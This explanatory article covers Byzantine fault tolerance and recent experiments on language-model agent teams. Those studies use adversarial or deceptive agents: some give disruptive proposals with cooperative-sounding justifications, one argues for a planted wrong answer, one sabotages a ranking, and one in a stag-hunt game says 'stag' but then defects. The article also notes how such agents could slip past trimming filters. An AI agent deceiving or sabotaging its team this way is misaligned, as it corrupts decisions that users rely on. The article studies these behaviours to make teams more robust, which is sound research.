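# How adversarial or faulty agents affect agreement and convergence in multi-agent teams

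## Faulty agents, agreement and three kinds of threshold

A multi-agent team is a group of programs, computers or robots that work on a common task by sending one another messages. The team often has to agree on something, such as the order of transactions in a shared database, the time on a set of clocks, the answer to a question or a plan of work. Some members may break down, make errors, refuse to change their position or work against the rest. Computer scientists have studied how such members affect the team's decision since the late 1970s. Physicists and sociologists have studied a related question, which is how large a determined minority must be to overturn the view of a whole population. Researchers now study both questions in teams of language models.

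A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies to written input. A language-model agent is a language model running inside ordinary software that gives it a role and a goal, passes it the other agents' messages, and forwards or carries out what it writes.

Most of these teams work in rounds. In each round, an agent sends out its current value, answer or plan, reads the messages it has received from the others, and updates its own. In a typical test, from *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), the honest agents start with random numbers between 0 and 50. Each round, every agent proposes a number to all the others with a short justification, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. No number earns a reward, so the game tests only the ability to agree.

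### Kinds of faulty member

An honest agent follows the team's procedure and pursues the shared goal, though it may make mistakes. A faulty agent departs from the procedure, whatever the reason. The mildest departure is a crash, after which the agent sends and receives nothing. Even a crash can mislead the other agents. Abraham (2019) notes in *The power of the adversary* that an agent may crash in the middle of sending a message, so that some agents receive its last value and others do not.

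Error-prone agents are harder to classify. An agent is faulty if it garbles a number it should have passed on, because it has broken the procedure. One that follows the procedure but gets the sum wrong is an honest agent of poor quality. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, put this weak agent in the same class as a saboteur because the other members cannot distinguish the two by their messages, though they concede that a weak agent may correct itself in a later round.

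A committed agent, which some papers call a stubborn agent or a zealot, promotes one position in every round and never changes it. The agent need not be hostile, and its position may be correct. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) uses committed agents to represent several real situations, including agents that follow an injected goal or rely on a poisoned source of information.

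An adversarial agent works against the shared goal on purpose, and unlike a committed agent it can adapt. In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, it reads the history, picks a disruptive number and writes a justification that sounds cooperative. Several adversarial agents can collude. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, told some adversaries to pull the honest agents towards high numbers and others to pull them towards low ones, to split the group. An agent may also do damage because someone malicious has misled it. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, gave some team members a wrong answer and presented it as correct. These members otherwise had the same instructions as the truthful ones, and they argued for the wrong answer without being told to deceive.

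The most general case is the Byzantine agent, which may do anything. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which generals surrounding a city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Unlike other faulty agents, a Byzantine agent can tell different members different things. Many recent papers use the word more loosely. The "Byzantine" agents of Berdoz and colleagues must send every recipient the same message, and those of Lee and colleagues include models that are merely weak. A result about "Byzantine agents" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the agents could do.

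### Agreement, validity and termination

*Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) states the three conditions that computer scientists use to define the task of deciding together. Agreement means that if one honest agent decides on a value, every honest agent decides on that value. Validity means that if all honest agents start with the same value, they must decide on it. Termination means that every honest agent decides after a finite number of rounds. The conditions cover only honest agents, since no procedure can force the others to comply.

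The validity condition rules out trivial solutions, such as a team whose members always answer "1" and so agree perfectly and finish at once. A weak form applies only when the team has no faulty members, and a strong form requires the decision to be a value that some honest agent started with. For teams that need only approximate agreement, the survey *Recent Results on Fault-Tolerant Consensus in Message-Passing Networks* (2016) gives a version in which the result must stay within the range of the honest agents' starting values.

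No form of validity requires the decision to be correct. Lamport and colleagues wanted to prevent a small number of traitors from bringing about a bad plan, but they called this condition "hard to formalize" and settled for a robust way of combining opinions, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can then change the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argued that in that case "neither decision could be called bad". This is reasonable for a choice between attack and retreat, but not for a question with a right answer, where an even division means that half of the honest members are wrong.

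Valid consensus means that all honest agents hold the same value and that this value meets a stated rule, which differs between studies. Berdoz and colleagues accept only a number that an honest agent started with. Anand and Pappas use the same term for any number that the honest agents share at the end, so a team would count as successful even if an adversary had persuaded the honest agents to adopt the adversary's number.

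A team can fail to reach valid consensus in two ways. It can stall, reaching no decision in the time allowed, which computer scientists call a loss of liveness. It can also reach a corrupted decision, one that is wrong or breaks the rules; computer scientists call it a loss of safety when the decision breaks the rules. Berdoz and colleagues found that their teams mostly stalled and rarely settled on an invalid number. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes the same pattern with committed agents. When these made up ten percent of the population, a Llama model's rate of consensus fell from 100% to 0%, yet across all the models tested the average final position moved by at most 0.15. A stall wastes time and money, but an operator can see it, whereas a corrupted decision looks like any other.

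### Quick agreement on a wrong answer

Convergence is the narrowing of differences between honest agents from one round to the next. It can stop short of exact agreement, so theorists also study approximate agreement, in which the final values need only lie within a small margin of each other. Exploration is the range of values, answers or plans that the team considers before it settles. Faster convergence leaves less time for exploration, because a team that converges in the first round has no time to find an option that nobody held at the start.

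Suppose that five agents must answer A or B, and B is correct. Two honest agents start with A and two with B. The fifth agent is adversarial and tells everyone A. Each honest agent then adopts the answer that most of the five have given. All four count three votes for A and two for B, so they all hold A after one round. The result satisfies agreement, termination and even strong validity, because two honest agents started with A, but the answer is wrong. If the fifth agent had been honest and correct, the team would have settled on B just as quickly, so the speed of agreement does not indicate whether the answer is correct.

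The agents in the example stall if the fifth agent is Byzantine and tells each of the others that it shares their belief. Those who hold A then count three to two for A, those who hold B count three to two for B, and nobody switches for as long as the fifth agent continues to do this.

The pull towards agreement can also help a team. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) describes teams of language models that ranked items by their importance for survival on the moon or at sea. When one member was given the worst possible ranking and told to sabotage the result, the teams did hardly any worse. The suggested explanation is that a team seeking compromise dilutes the saboteur's ranking just as it dilutes an expert's. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the general point that agreement and accuracy are separate.

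### The guarantee bound, the tipping point and the break-even share

Published figures for the share of faulty or adversarial agents a team can tolerate range from under a tenth to more than four fifths. Much of this variation arises because the studies measure three different things.

The guarantee bound is the largest number of faulty agents that a procedure can withstand, whatever those agents do. *The threshold adversary* (Decentralized Thoughts, 2019) explains that such a result covers every possible adversary up to that number. The bound depends on the procedure and on communication conditions. The best-known case, for unsigned messages, requires fewer than one third of the agents to be faulty.

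The bound is a poor predictor of whether a particular team will agree. Below it, a procedure that works exists, but the team may not be using it. Anand and Pappas ran teams of 15 honest agents, all copies of the small model Llama-3.2-3B. When they added two adversaries, well below the bound, the share of runs that ended in agreement ranged from none to eight out of ten, depending on the settings. Above the bound, some adversary can defeat the team, but the one it faces may be too simple to do so. When the same agents used a trimming filter, which discards the highest and lowest values received before each update, they agreed almost every time, even with more than a third of the team adversarial. The adversaries were pushing towards extreme values, which the filter discards. Anand and Pappas add that an adversary proposing numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter.

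Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) overlook this distinction in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* when they write that teams of language models often tolerate more malicious members than the one-third bound allows, up to six of seven. In their first experiments, the malicious members were weaker models, for example GPT-3.5-turbo beside GPT-4o-mini, and the test used ten questions chosen to separate weak models from strong ones. On the mathematics questions, between 63% and 71% of the individual answers were right before the agents exchanged anything. If six of the seven agents had deliberately given wrong answers, at most one in seven (14%) would have been right.

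Lee and colleagues later tested Zheng and colleagues' method, which was built on these findings and gives more weight to confident agents. The team of agents they tested had four strong members (GPT-5), two weak ones (GPT-4o) and one adversary that always reported full confidence. On commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it, a drop that six weak models had not caused.

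The tipping point is the share or ratio of committed agents above which a population abandons its established position. It is an observed quantity, specific to the model, question and form of pressure. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), for instance, defines it as the smallest committed share that flips the population in half of the runs. Populations do not always keep their new position. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that a population could keep its new opinion after the committed agents left, but the populations of Magistrali and Shani drifted back towards their old behaviour.

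The break-even share is the adversarial share at which a team does no better than one honest agent working alone. This share can be low. If five agents answer a two-option question by majority vote, and each is independently right 70% of the time, the team is right 84% of the time. Replacing one member with an adversary that always votes for the wrong answer lowers the team's accuracy to 65%, which is worse than a single honest agent's. If each honest agent is right 80% of the time, the team is right 82% of the time with one adversary, just above break-even, and 51% of the time with two.

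Experiments show the same sensitivity. Wolf and colleagues built a layered team of seven language models in which the last one, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote the final answer. One deceptive member cut the team's score on a standard question-answering test from 49.2% to 37.9%, which erased its gain over the single model. A sound agreement procedure would withstand one adversary in seven, which is far below one third, but the same share can eliminate a team's whole advantage.

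Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, had one agent read the opinions of five peers and then decide. With most of the models tested, an older group that included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the deciding agent's accuracy held up with one or two adversarial peers but collapsed with three. However, even five honest peers made the agent only slightly more accurate, if at all, than it was alone. When the team's advantage is that small, the break-even share of adversarial peers is close to zero, well below the share at which accuracy collapses.

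### Two ways of counting adversaries

The adversarial share, f, is the number of adversarial, faulty or committed agents divided by all agents in the team. The adversarial ratio, z, divides the same number by the remaining agents only. With a such agents and h others, f = a/(a + h) and z = a/h, from which it follows that

f = z/(1 + z) and z = f/(1 − f).

In one experiment, De Marzo and colleagues placed 35 committed agents beside 50 ordinary ones. They call the ratio of committed to ordinary agents, z = 35/50 = 0.70, a "fraction", but the committed agents' share of the whole group is f = 35/85 = 0.41. A reader could easily mistake z for that share and conclude that the committed agents outnumbered the rest by more than two to one, when they were a minority. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, by contrast, gives its percentages as shares of the whole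 population.

| Study | Adversarial or committed agents | Other agents | z | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues, smallest dose | 1 | 8 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Wolf and colleagues | 1 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Berdoz and colleagues, largest dose | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| De Marzo and colleagues, first case | 35 | 50 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Ko and colleagues, point of collapse | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
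| De Marzo and colleagues, second case | 225 | 50 | 4.50 | 0.82 |

The choice between a ratio and a share hardly matters for small numbers, since a ratio of 0.05 is a share of 0.048, but it does matter near the thresholds. The one-third bound corresponds to a ratio of z = 0.50, so a team at "40%" is inside the bound if the figure is a ratio and outside it if the figure is a share. The share also depends on which agents are counted. In the work of Ko and colleagues, three adversaries are a majority of the five peers but exactly half of the team when the deciding agent is included.

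The way adversaries are introduced also matters. Berdoz and colleagues added them to a fixed group of eight honest agents, which made the team larger, and their larger teams agreed less often even when every agent was honest. Magistrali and Shani replaced members of a team of twelve, which kept the size constant but removed an honest agent for each adversary. Two experiments with the same f can therefore disrupt a team to different degrees. The adversaries' influence also depends on more than their number. De Marzo and colleagues point out that an agent responds to the opinions it sees, so a small group that posts more often than the others can have as much influence as a much larger one.

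## How many faulty agents an agreement procedure can tolerate

The one-third bound comes from *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), which dealt with processors that must agree on a clock time or a sensor reading although some of them are faulty. In a group of three, a faulty processor can give the two good ones different values, so that each counts a different set of votes. The good processors can outvote it only if it gives both of them the same value. Lamport recalls in a note on the paper that, before it, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

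Let N be the number of agents in the team and B the number of faulty agents that a procedure has to withstand. The adversarial share is f = B/N.

### Three agents, one of them Byzantine

Lamport and colleagues reduced the problem to a single agent, the commander, that sends an order to the others, its lieutenants. All honest lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is honest, it must be the order the commander sent. A team that can do this can also settle other questions by having each agent take a turn as commander and send its own value. All honest agents then hold the same list of values and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote.

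One faulty agent can prevent agreement among a commander and two lieutenants. Suppose the commander is honest and orders an attack, but Lieutenant 2 is faulty and tells Lieutenant 1 that the order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must attack because the commander is honest. Now suppose the commander is faulty instead. It orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports its order to Lieutenant 1. Lieutenant 1 has received the same two messages as before, so it attacks again. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey its order to retreat, so the two honest lieutenants do different things.

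More rounds of messages do not help, because the faulty agent can keep its story consistent in every round. Lamport and colleagues advised readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen such arguments produce convincing proofs of false results. The 1980 paper contains the rigorous proof, which covers procedures with an unlimited number of rounds.

The result for three agents also limits larger teams. Suppose that some procedure allowed six agents to reach agreement despite two faulty ones. Three agents could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One faulty agent would corrupt only two of the simulated six, so the three agents could reach agreement despite it. Since three agents cannot do this, no such procedure for six exists. The same argument rules out every team of three or more in which the number of agents N is at most three times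 the number of faulty agents B. Agreement therefore requires N ≥ 3B + 1, which means that fewer than one third of the agents can be faulty.

Four agents are enough to reach agreement when one of them is faulty. The commander sends its order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what it received to the other two, and each follows the majority of its three reports. If one lieutenant is faulty, an honest lieutenant still gets the true order from the commander and from the other honest lieutenant, which makes a majority. If the commander is faulty, all three lieutenants are honest and have the same three reports, so they reach the same result, even if the reports all differ and they must use a default.

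For larger B, Lamport and colleagues apply this exchange recursively, with each lieutenant acting as commander for the report it passes on. The number of messages their procedure needs to agree on one commander's order rises steeply, from 9 in a team of four with one faulty agent to 156 in a team of seven with two and 3,609 in a team of ten with three.

Asking only for approximate agreement does not lower the bound. Suppose that three agents could agree on a time of attack to within ten minutes despite one faulty agent. The commander could then use 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant that settles on 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one that settles on 1:50 or later would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided. Two honest lieutenants whose times were within ten minutes would then always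 make the same choice, which three agents cannot guarantee when one is faulty. *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a simpler proof of the same limit for approximate agreement and clock synchronisation.

### Signatures, crashes and late messages

The three-agent argument depends on a lieutenant's ability to misreport an order. A lieutenant loses that ability if agents sign their messages and nobody can forge or alter a signed message. If a faulty commander sends contradictory orders, the two lieutenants show each other the signed originals, see that the commander is faulty, and fall back on the same default. Lamport and colleagues proved that with signatures, the honest lieutenants can agree on a commander's order no matter how many of the other agents are faulty.

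A signature shows who sent a value, but not whether the value is right. If three of five agents are faulty, they can all sign the same wrong value and win any majority vote. A vote therefore needs an honest majority, N ≥ 2B + 1, the same figure Lamport's note gives for signed messages. He adds that when faults are accidental, the signatures need only be safe against random errors, so they take little computation. Signatures must be cryptographically secure when agents are adversarial.

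Agents that fail only by crashing never send a false value, so a team can tolerate any number of crashes if messages always arrive within a known time. Without a known time limit, an agent cannot distinguish a crashed agent from a slow one. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) showed how the number of faulty agents a team can tolerate depends on the type of fault and the timing of messages.

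| Type of fault | Messages arrive within a known time | A limit exists, but it is unknown or holds only from some later moment | No limit on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | any number | N ≥ 2B + 1 (f below 1/2) | not even one |
| Byzantine, signed messages | any number | N ≥ 3B + 1 (f below 1/3) | not even one |
| Byzantine, unsigned messages | N ≥ 3B + 1 (f below 1/3) | N ≥ 3B + 1 (f below 1/3) | not even one |

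A team of ten agents that must tolerate five crashes illustrates the middle column. If five agents receive no messages from the other five, they must decide alone, because the others may have crashed. But if the others are only slow, they will also decide alone, and the two halves may choose different values.

Signatures do not improve the bound in the middle column either. An agent can wait for at most N − B replies, because the B faulty agents may never answer. Two agents that each wait for N − B replies share at least N − 2B sources. When N = 3B, the shared sources may be just the B faulty agents, which may have signed one value for the first agent and a different value for the second. When N = 3B + 1, the two agents share at least B + 1 sources, so at least one of those sources is honest.

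The last column applies to procedures that follow fixed rules and must always finish. Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1986) point out in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that procedures that use chance can still reach exact agreement with probability 1. They also gave a procedure that reaches approximate agreement with no limit on delay, but it requires more than five times as many agents as faults.

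### Rounds and missing links

Exact agreement also takes time. A post on Decentralized Thoughts (2019) proves that any procedure that tolerates B crashes needs at least B + 1 rounds in some run, if the team has at least B + 2 agents. The delay can arise when a faulty agent sends its value to only one other faulty agent before crashing, the second agent does the same in the next round, and so on. After B rounds the value may have reached a single honest agent, which needs one more round to pass it on. Aspnes, in a chapter on synchronous agreement, credits the original result to Dolev and Strong in 1983, who built on a proof by Fischer and Lynch. He also explains that signatures do not shorten the process, because a Byzantine agent can hold back a properly signed value until the last round and then show it to only some of the others.

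A team of 100 built to withstand 33 faulty agents may need 34 rounds. Procedures that make random choices finish in a constant number of rounds on average, regardless of team size. Long runs are still possible, but their probability falls exponentially with their length.

All these figures assume that every agent can send messages directly to every other. If some links are missing, some agents need others to relay their messages. The connectivity of a network is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut it into separate parts. Fischer and colleagues proved that unsigned agreement requires a connectivity above 2B. Suppose two honest agents can reach each other only through 2B others, half of them faulty. The receiver gets B reports of one message and B of another, and cannot tell which to believe. With 2B + 1 separate routes, most routes contain only honest agents.

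This condition can be far stricter than the one-third bound. A ring has a connectivity of 2, because removing any two agents that are not neighbours splits it into two parts. So no procedure for unsigned messages can guarantee agreement in a ring of a thousand agents with a single Byzantine member, although f is only 0.001. Lamport and colleagues showed that signed messages allow agreement whenever the honest agents can reach one another along routes that pass only through honest agents. Agreement then takes up to B + d rounds, where d is the number of steps between the two honest agents farthest apart.

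### Repeated averaging and the committed agent

The procedures above need a good deal of bookkeeping, since each agent must record who reported what about whom. Repeated averaging is much simpler. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed it in 1974 as a model of how a group of people might pool their opinions. In each round, agent i replaces its value with a weighted average of its own value and those of the agents it hears from:

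xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t),

where the weights wᵢⱼ are zero or positive and add up to 1 for each agent. If all agents follow the rule and the links between them work in both directions and connect the whole team, their values converge on a weighted average of the starting values, as *Resilient Consensus via Voronoi Communication Graphs* (2022) notes for groups of robots.

When agents repeatedly average their values, a single agent that never changes its own value eventually draws the others to it, regardless of where they started. Suppose that three honest agents start at 10, 20 and 30, and that a fourth always reports 50. In each round, every honest agent replaces its value with the average of all four. After one round, the honest agents all hold (10 + 20 + 30 + 50)/4 = 27.5. After two, they hold 33.1, and after ten, 48.3. Each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance to 50, so the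 honest agents converge to 50.

The honest agents agree with each other almost at once, then move together towards a value that none of them originally held. With equal weights and all links present, each round multiplies their distance from the committed agent's value by 1 − f, where f is the adversarial share of the team. This share therefore affects only how long the honest agents take to converge on that value. One committed agent among 100 halves the distance about every 69 rounds. If several committed agents promote different values, the honest agents converge on the average of those values, regardless of where they began.

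In a network with missing links, the honest agents still converge to 50, but more slowly, provided that the committed agent's value can reach each of them directly or through others. The values can settle only when each honest agent's value equals the average of the values it hears. At that point, the honest agent farthest from 50 can match its average only if every agent it hears from is just as far away, and the same is true of the agents they hear from. This chain eventually reaches the committed agent, whose distance from 50 is zero, so the largest distance must also be zero.

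### Discarding extreme values

Dolev and colleagues protected averaging with a trimming filter. Each agent collects the values of all N agents, including its own, and sorts them as

v₁ ≤ v₂ ≤ … ≤ v_N.

The procedure discards the B lowest and B highest values, then averages the lowest remaining value and every Bth value after it. When B = 1, this includes all the remaining values.

In the example, each honest agent sorts 10, 20, 30 and 50, discards 10 and 50, and moves to 25. All three agree after one round and stay at 25, because the filter removes the 50 in every later round.

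A Byzantine agent can delay agreement. Suppose three honest agents hold 10, 20 and 30, and the Byzantine agent sends 0 to one of them and 50 to another. The first sorts 0, 10, 20, 30 and moves to 15, the average of the middle two values. The second sorts 10, 20, 30, 50 and moves to 25. The third ends up somewhere between 15 and 25, whatever the Byzantine agent sends it. The range of honest values has halved, from 20 to 10, and it will halve again if the Byzantine agent does the same in the next round.

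The filter keeps every honest agent within the range of the honest values. At most B of the values in the list are false. If a false value survives the trimming, the agent has discarded B values at least as high and B at least as low. Because the survivor is false, at most B − 1 of the discarded values are false, so each group of B contains at least one honest value. Every surviving value therefore lies between two honest ones.

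Agreement comes closer because any two honest agents have the same entries in their lists except for the B that faulty agents may have falsified. Dolev and colleagues proved that when N ≥ 3B + 1, each round divides the honest range by at least

c = ⌊(N − 2B − 1)/B⌋ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives a direct link between the adversarial share and speed. In a team of 100, c is 18 with five faulty agents, 8 with ten, and only 2 with 33. Even at the slowest rate, honest values spread over a range of 50 lie within 1 of each other after six rounds, whereas exact agreement with 33 faulty agents can take 34.

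The adversary can still influence the team's final value despite the filter. The honest values in the example average 20, but a fourth agent that reports the same high value to everyone moves the filtered result to 25, and a low value moves it to 15. Both results are valid because they lie between 10 and 30. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that no resilient procedure can guarantee the true average of the honest values.

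### Networks in which local trimming works

In a large network, an agent hears only from its neighbours, so it has to trim a shorter list. Vaidya, Tseng and Liang (2012), in *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs*, studied a version in which the agent always keeps its own value. If agent i hears from dᵢ others, it discards the B lowest and B highest of the values it received and computes

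xᵢ(t + 1) = [xᵢ(t) + Σ wⱼ] / (dᵢ − 2B + 1),

where the sum runs over the dᵢ − 2B values wⱼ that remain. In the four-agent example this gives 20, 25 and 25 after the first round instead of 25 for everyone, because the agent at 10 continues to count its own value.

Vaidya and colleagues found the exact condition under which this works. Suppose up to B agents, which may be faulty, are set aside, and the others are divided into left, middle and right groups, of which only the middle may be empty. However this is done, at least one agent in the left or right group must hear from at least B + 1 agents in the other two of these groups combined.

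If a division fails this test, the adversary can prevent the team from agreeing. Suppose the agents on the left start at 10, those on the right at 30, and any in the middle somewhere in between. The faulty agents report a number below 10 to the left group and one above 30 to the right group. An agent on the left then sees at most B values above 10, from the honest agents outside its group, and at most B below 10, from the faulty ones. Either set could be the false one, so the agent can be sure of staying within the honest range only if it stays at 10. The agents on the right stay at 30 for the same reason. This applies to every rule that uses only the latest values and keeps the agents within the honest range.

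A cube with an agent at each corner and a link along each edge fails the test for B = 1. Suppose the four agents on the bottom start at 10 and the four on top start at 30. A bottom agent receives 10, 10 and 30 from its three neighbours, discards one 10 and the 30, and stays at 10. A top agent stays at 30 in the same way, so the two groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty. The cube has a connectivity of 3, so the more elaborate relaying procedures could tolerate one Byzantine agent there.

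One eight-agent network that passes has three core agents, each linked to every other agent, and five outer agents linked only to the core. It needs 18 links, against 28 if every pair were linked. Setting aside any one agent leaves at least two core agents. If they are in the same group, every agent in the opposite group hears both of them. If they are in opposite groups, any further agent gives one of them a second source outside its own group. Vaidya and colleagues call this a core network, and it works for any B if the core has 2B + 1 agents and the whole team has more than 3B agents.

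A team close to the one-third bound can fail even when its agents have many links. Vaidya and colleagues describe a network of seven agents in which each hears from five of the other six. The network cannot tolerate two faulty agents (B = 2), although it has 3B + 1 agents and a connectivity of 5. A core network of the same size can tolerate two, and only one pair of its agents is unlinked.

LeBlanc and co-authors studied the same problem at the same time for faulty agents that must send every neighbour the same value. Their measure is r-robustness. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate, non-empty groups of agents, at least one group has a member that hears from r or more agents outside its group. The cube is only 1-robust, since each agent on one face hears from just one agent on the opposite face.

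*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) states that trimming works in any (2B + 1)-robust network. This also holds when B limits the faulty agents in each agent's neighbourhood, so a large network may contain many more than B in total. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022), some 2B-robust networks fail. Others work, such as the fully linked team of four in the example, which is only 2-robust but passes the exact test for one faulty agent. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives an exact condition for networks with at most B faulty agents in total, each sending the same value to all its neighbours. The condition uses a refined version of the robustness measure that also counts how many agents have enough outside sources.

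A network's robustness can be much lower than its connectivity. The 2012 paper on complex networks describes two groups whose members discard the values from the opposite group. Suppose each group has ten agents, all linked to one another, and each agent also has one partner in the other group. The connectivity is 10, so the relaying procedures could withstand four Byzantine agents. But if trimming is set for one faulty agent and the two groups start at different numbers, every agent discards its partner's value and the team never agrees.

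The trimming agents need no map of the network and do not have to identify the faulty members, and the survey presents the stronger condition as the tradeoff for that simplicity. But the designer has to know that the network is robust enough. Checking this requires going through every possible division of the agents into groups. With four groups, there are up to 4ᴺ divisions of N agents, or about a trillion for 20 agents. One way to avoid this check is to build a suitable network from the start. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) and *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) study how to reach the greatest possible robustness with the fewest links. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that agents need fewer links if they relay values over several steps.

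Another option is to give up exact agreement. In *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization*, the honest agents use the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, under which each agent always gives some weight to its own starting value. If that weight is one half and the other half goes to the ordinary average, the honest agents in the four-agent example settle at 21, 26 and 31. They don't agree, but the committed agent moves their average from 20 to 26 rather than to 50. In the paper's simulations, this rule did better than trimming, particularly in networks with few links.

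### How to read a guarantee bound

The bound N ≥ 3B + 1 means only that some procedure can tolerate B faulty agents in a team of N. A team that uses a different procedure can fail with far fewer faulty agents than the bound allows, as the language-model teams of Anand and Pappas did. Plain averaging is an extreme case, since one committed agent in 100 (f = 0.01) pulls the whole team to its own position.

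Above the bound, the outcome depends on what the adversary does. Suppose the example has a second faulty agent, so that two of the five are faulty (f = 0.40), and the honest agents discard two values from each end. If both faulty agents send 50 to everyone, each honest agent sorts 10, 20, 30, 50, 50 and keeps only the 30, so they all agree on a valid number after one round. But if, in every round, both faulty agents send 0 to the agent at 10 and 50 to the agent at 30, while one sends 0 and the other 50 to the agent at 20, each honest agent keeps the value it already had and the team never agrees. Someone who tested only the first attack would conclude that the team can tolerate 40% faulty agents.

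The guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of B. If the honest agents in this team of five expect only one faulty agent and discard one value from each end, one of the two 50s remains in every round. The honest agents move to 33.3, then to 38.9, and continue towards 50, as they did without a filter.

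## Agreement tests with language-model agents

The one-third bound assumes a team follows a suitable procedure, but most teams of language models don't follow one. Each agent reads the messages it receives and chooses its next proposal freely, so agreement depends on the model, its instructions and the rule that ends the discussion. Two studies from 2026, by Berdoz and colleagues and by Anand and Pappas, tested whether such teams could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50.

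### The number game with a stopping vote

Each round of the game that Berdoz and colleagues designed has two steps. In the first, every agent reads its current number, its private notes and a summary of the previous round with the other agents' numbers and shortened justifications. It replies with a new number, a public justification and new notes. In the second, it sees all the numbers for the current round and votes on whether to stop.

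A run reaches valid consensus if two thirds of all agents vote to stop and all honest agents hold the same number, one that an honest agent started with. If the vote passes but the numbers fail this test, the consensus is invalid. If no vote passes in 50 rounds, the run times out.

The adversaries can propose any number, abstain, and change tactics during the game. They must send everyone the same message, and they cannot impersonate another agent or block messages.

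Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without adversaries, in teams of 4, 8 and 16 agents. Only 41.6% of these games reached valid consensus. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games, while the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Success also fell with team size, from 46.6% for teams of 4 to 33.3% for teams of 16.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four adversaries to a group of eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B and ran 25 games for each number of adversaries. Even one adversary made valid consensus much rarer. Most of the failures were timeouts, and invalid consensus stayed rare however many adversaries there were. They concluded that the adversaries harmed the team mainly by preventing agreement, and rarely by steering it to a bad number.

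### How far the rules explain the stalling

That conclusion depends partly on the rules of the game. The adversaries had instructions to prevent agreement and won if time ran out. They had no number of their own to promote. The scoring also favours timeouts, because a run in which all eight honest agents adopt an adversary's number still counts as a timeout if too few of them vote to stop. Even if every adversary votes to stop, an invalid result needs the votes of at least four honest agents.

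The definition of valid consensus is also stricter than the one behind the one-third bound. Suppose nine agents start with nine different numbers, and one of them is an adversary that behaves exactly like an honest agent. The others cannot identify it from its messages, so no procedure can guarantee that the team will avoid its number. The low rate of invalid results in these runs therefore reflects the tactics the adversaries chose rather than any protection built into the game.

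The stopping vote matters too, because adversaries count towards the total. Their instructions describe voting to continue as usually the best choice. If they all follow that advice, the honest agents must supply every vote needed to stop.

| Adversaries | Team size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents (of eight) who can withhold their vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
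| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

With three or four adversaries, each honest agent therefore has a veto, but a veto alone would usually only delay the end of the game. If all eight honest agents already held the same number and each voted to stop with 90% probability, independently in every round, all eight would vote to stop in 43% of rounds, and the game would almost certainly end within ten rounds. The team can stall until round 50 only if at least one honest agent repeatedly refuses to stop.

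The instructions could well produce such an agent. To win under the honest agents' rules, "ALL agents must propose the SAME value" and vote to stop. The separate voting instructions require only that all honest agents appear to agree, and add that adversaries may never do so. An agent that takes the first rule literally will never vote to stop while an adversary proposes a different number. An agent that follows the voting instructions has to guess who is honest and judge whether the shared number was one of the starting numbers, which the summary may no longer show.

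These rules probably explain much of the stalling with three or four adversaries, but they cannot explain all of it. Many teams timed out with no adversaries at all, even though six votes out of eight were enough. The first adversary did not raise the number of votes needed, so the sharp drop it caused must have another source, such as its messages or the literal reading of "all agents". This explanation is an inference from the published prompts, and Berdoz and colleagues did not test it. They could do so by counting how many timed-out teams already held a single number in round 50.

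The rule decides the outcome more clearly in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), where four agents play a hunting game. Each agent earns 10 points if all four choose the stag. An agent that chooses the hare always earns 3, and one that chooses the stag earns nothing if any other agent chooses the hare. Each agent announces one word before choosing. When one adversary announced "stag" and then chose the hare, full cooperation fell to zero, because the rule requires all four to choose the stag. The other agents' behaviour is more informative, as they chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second.

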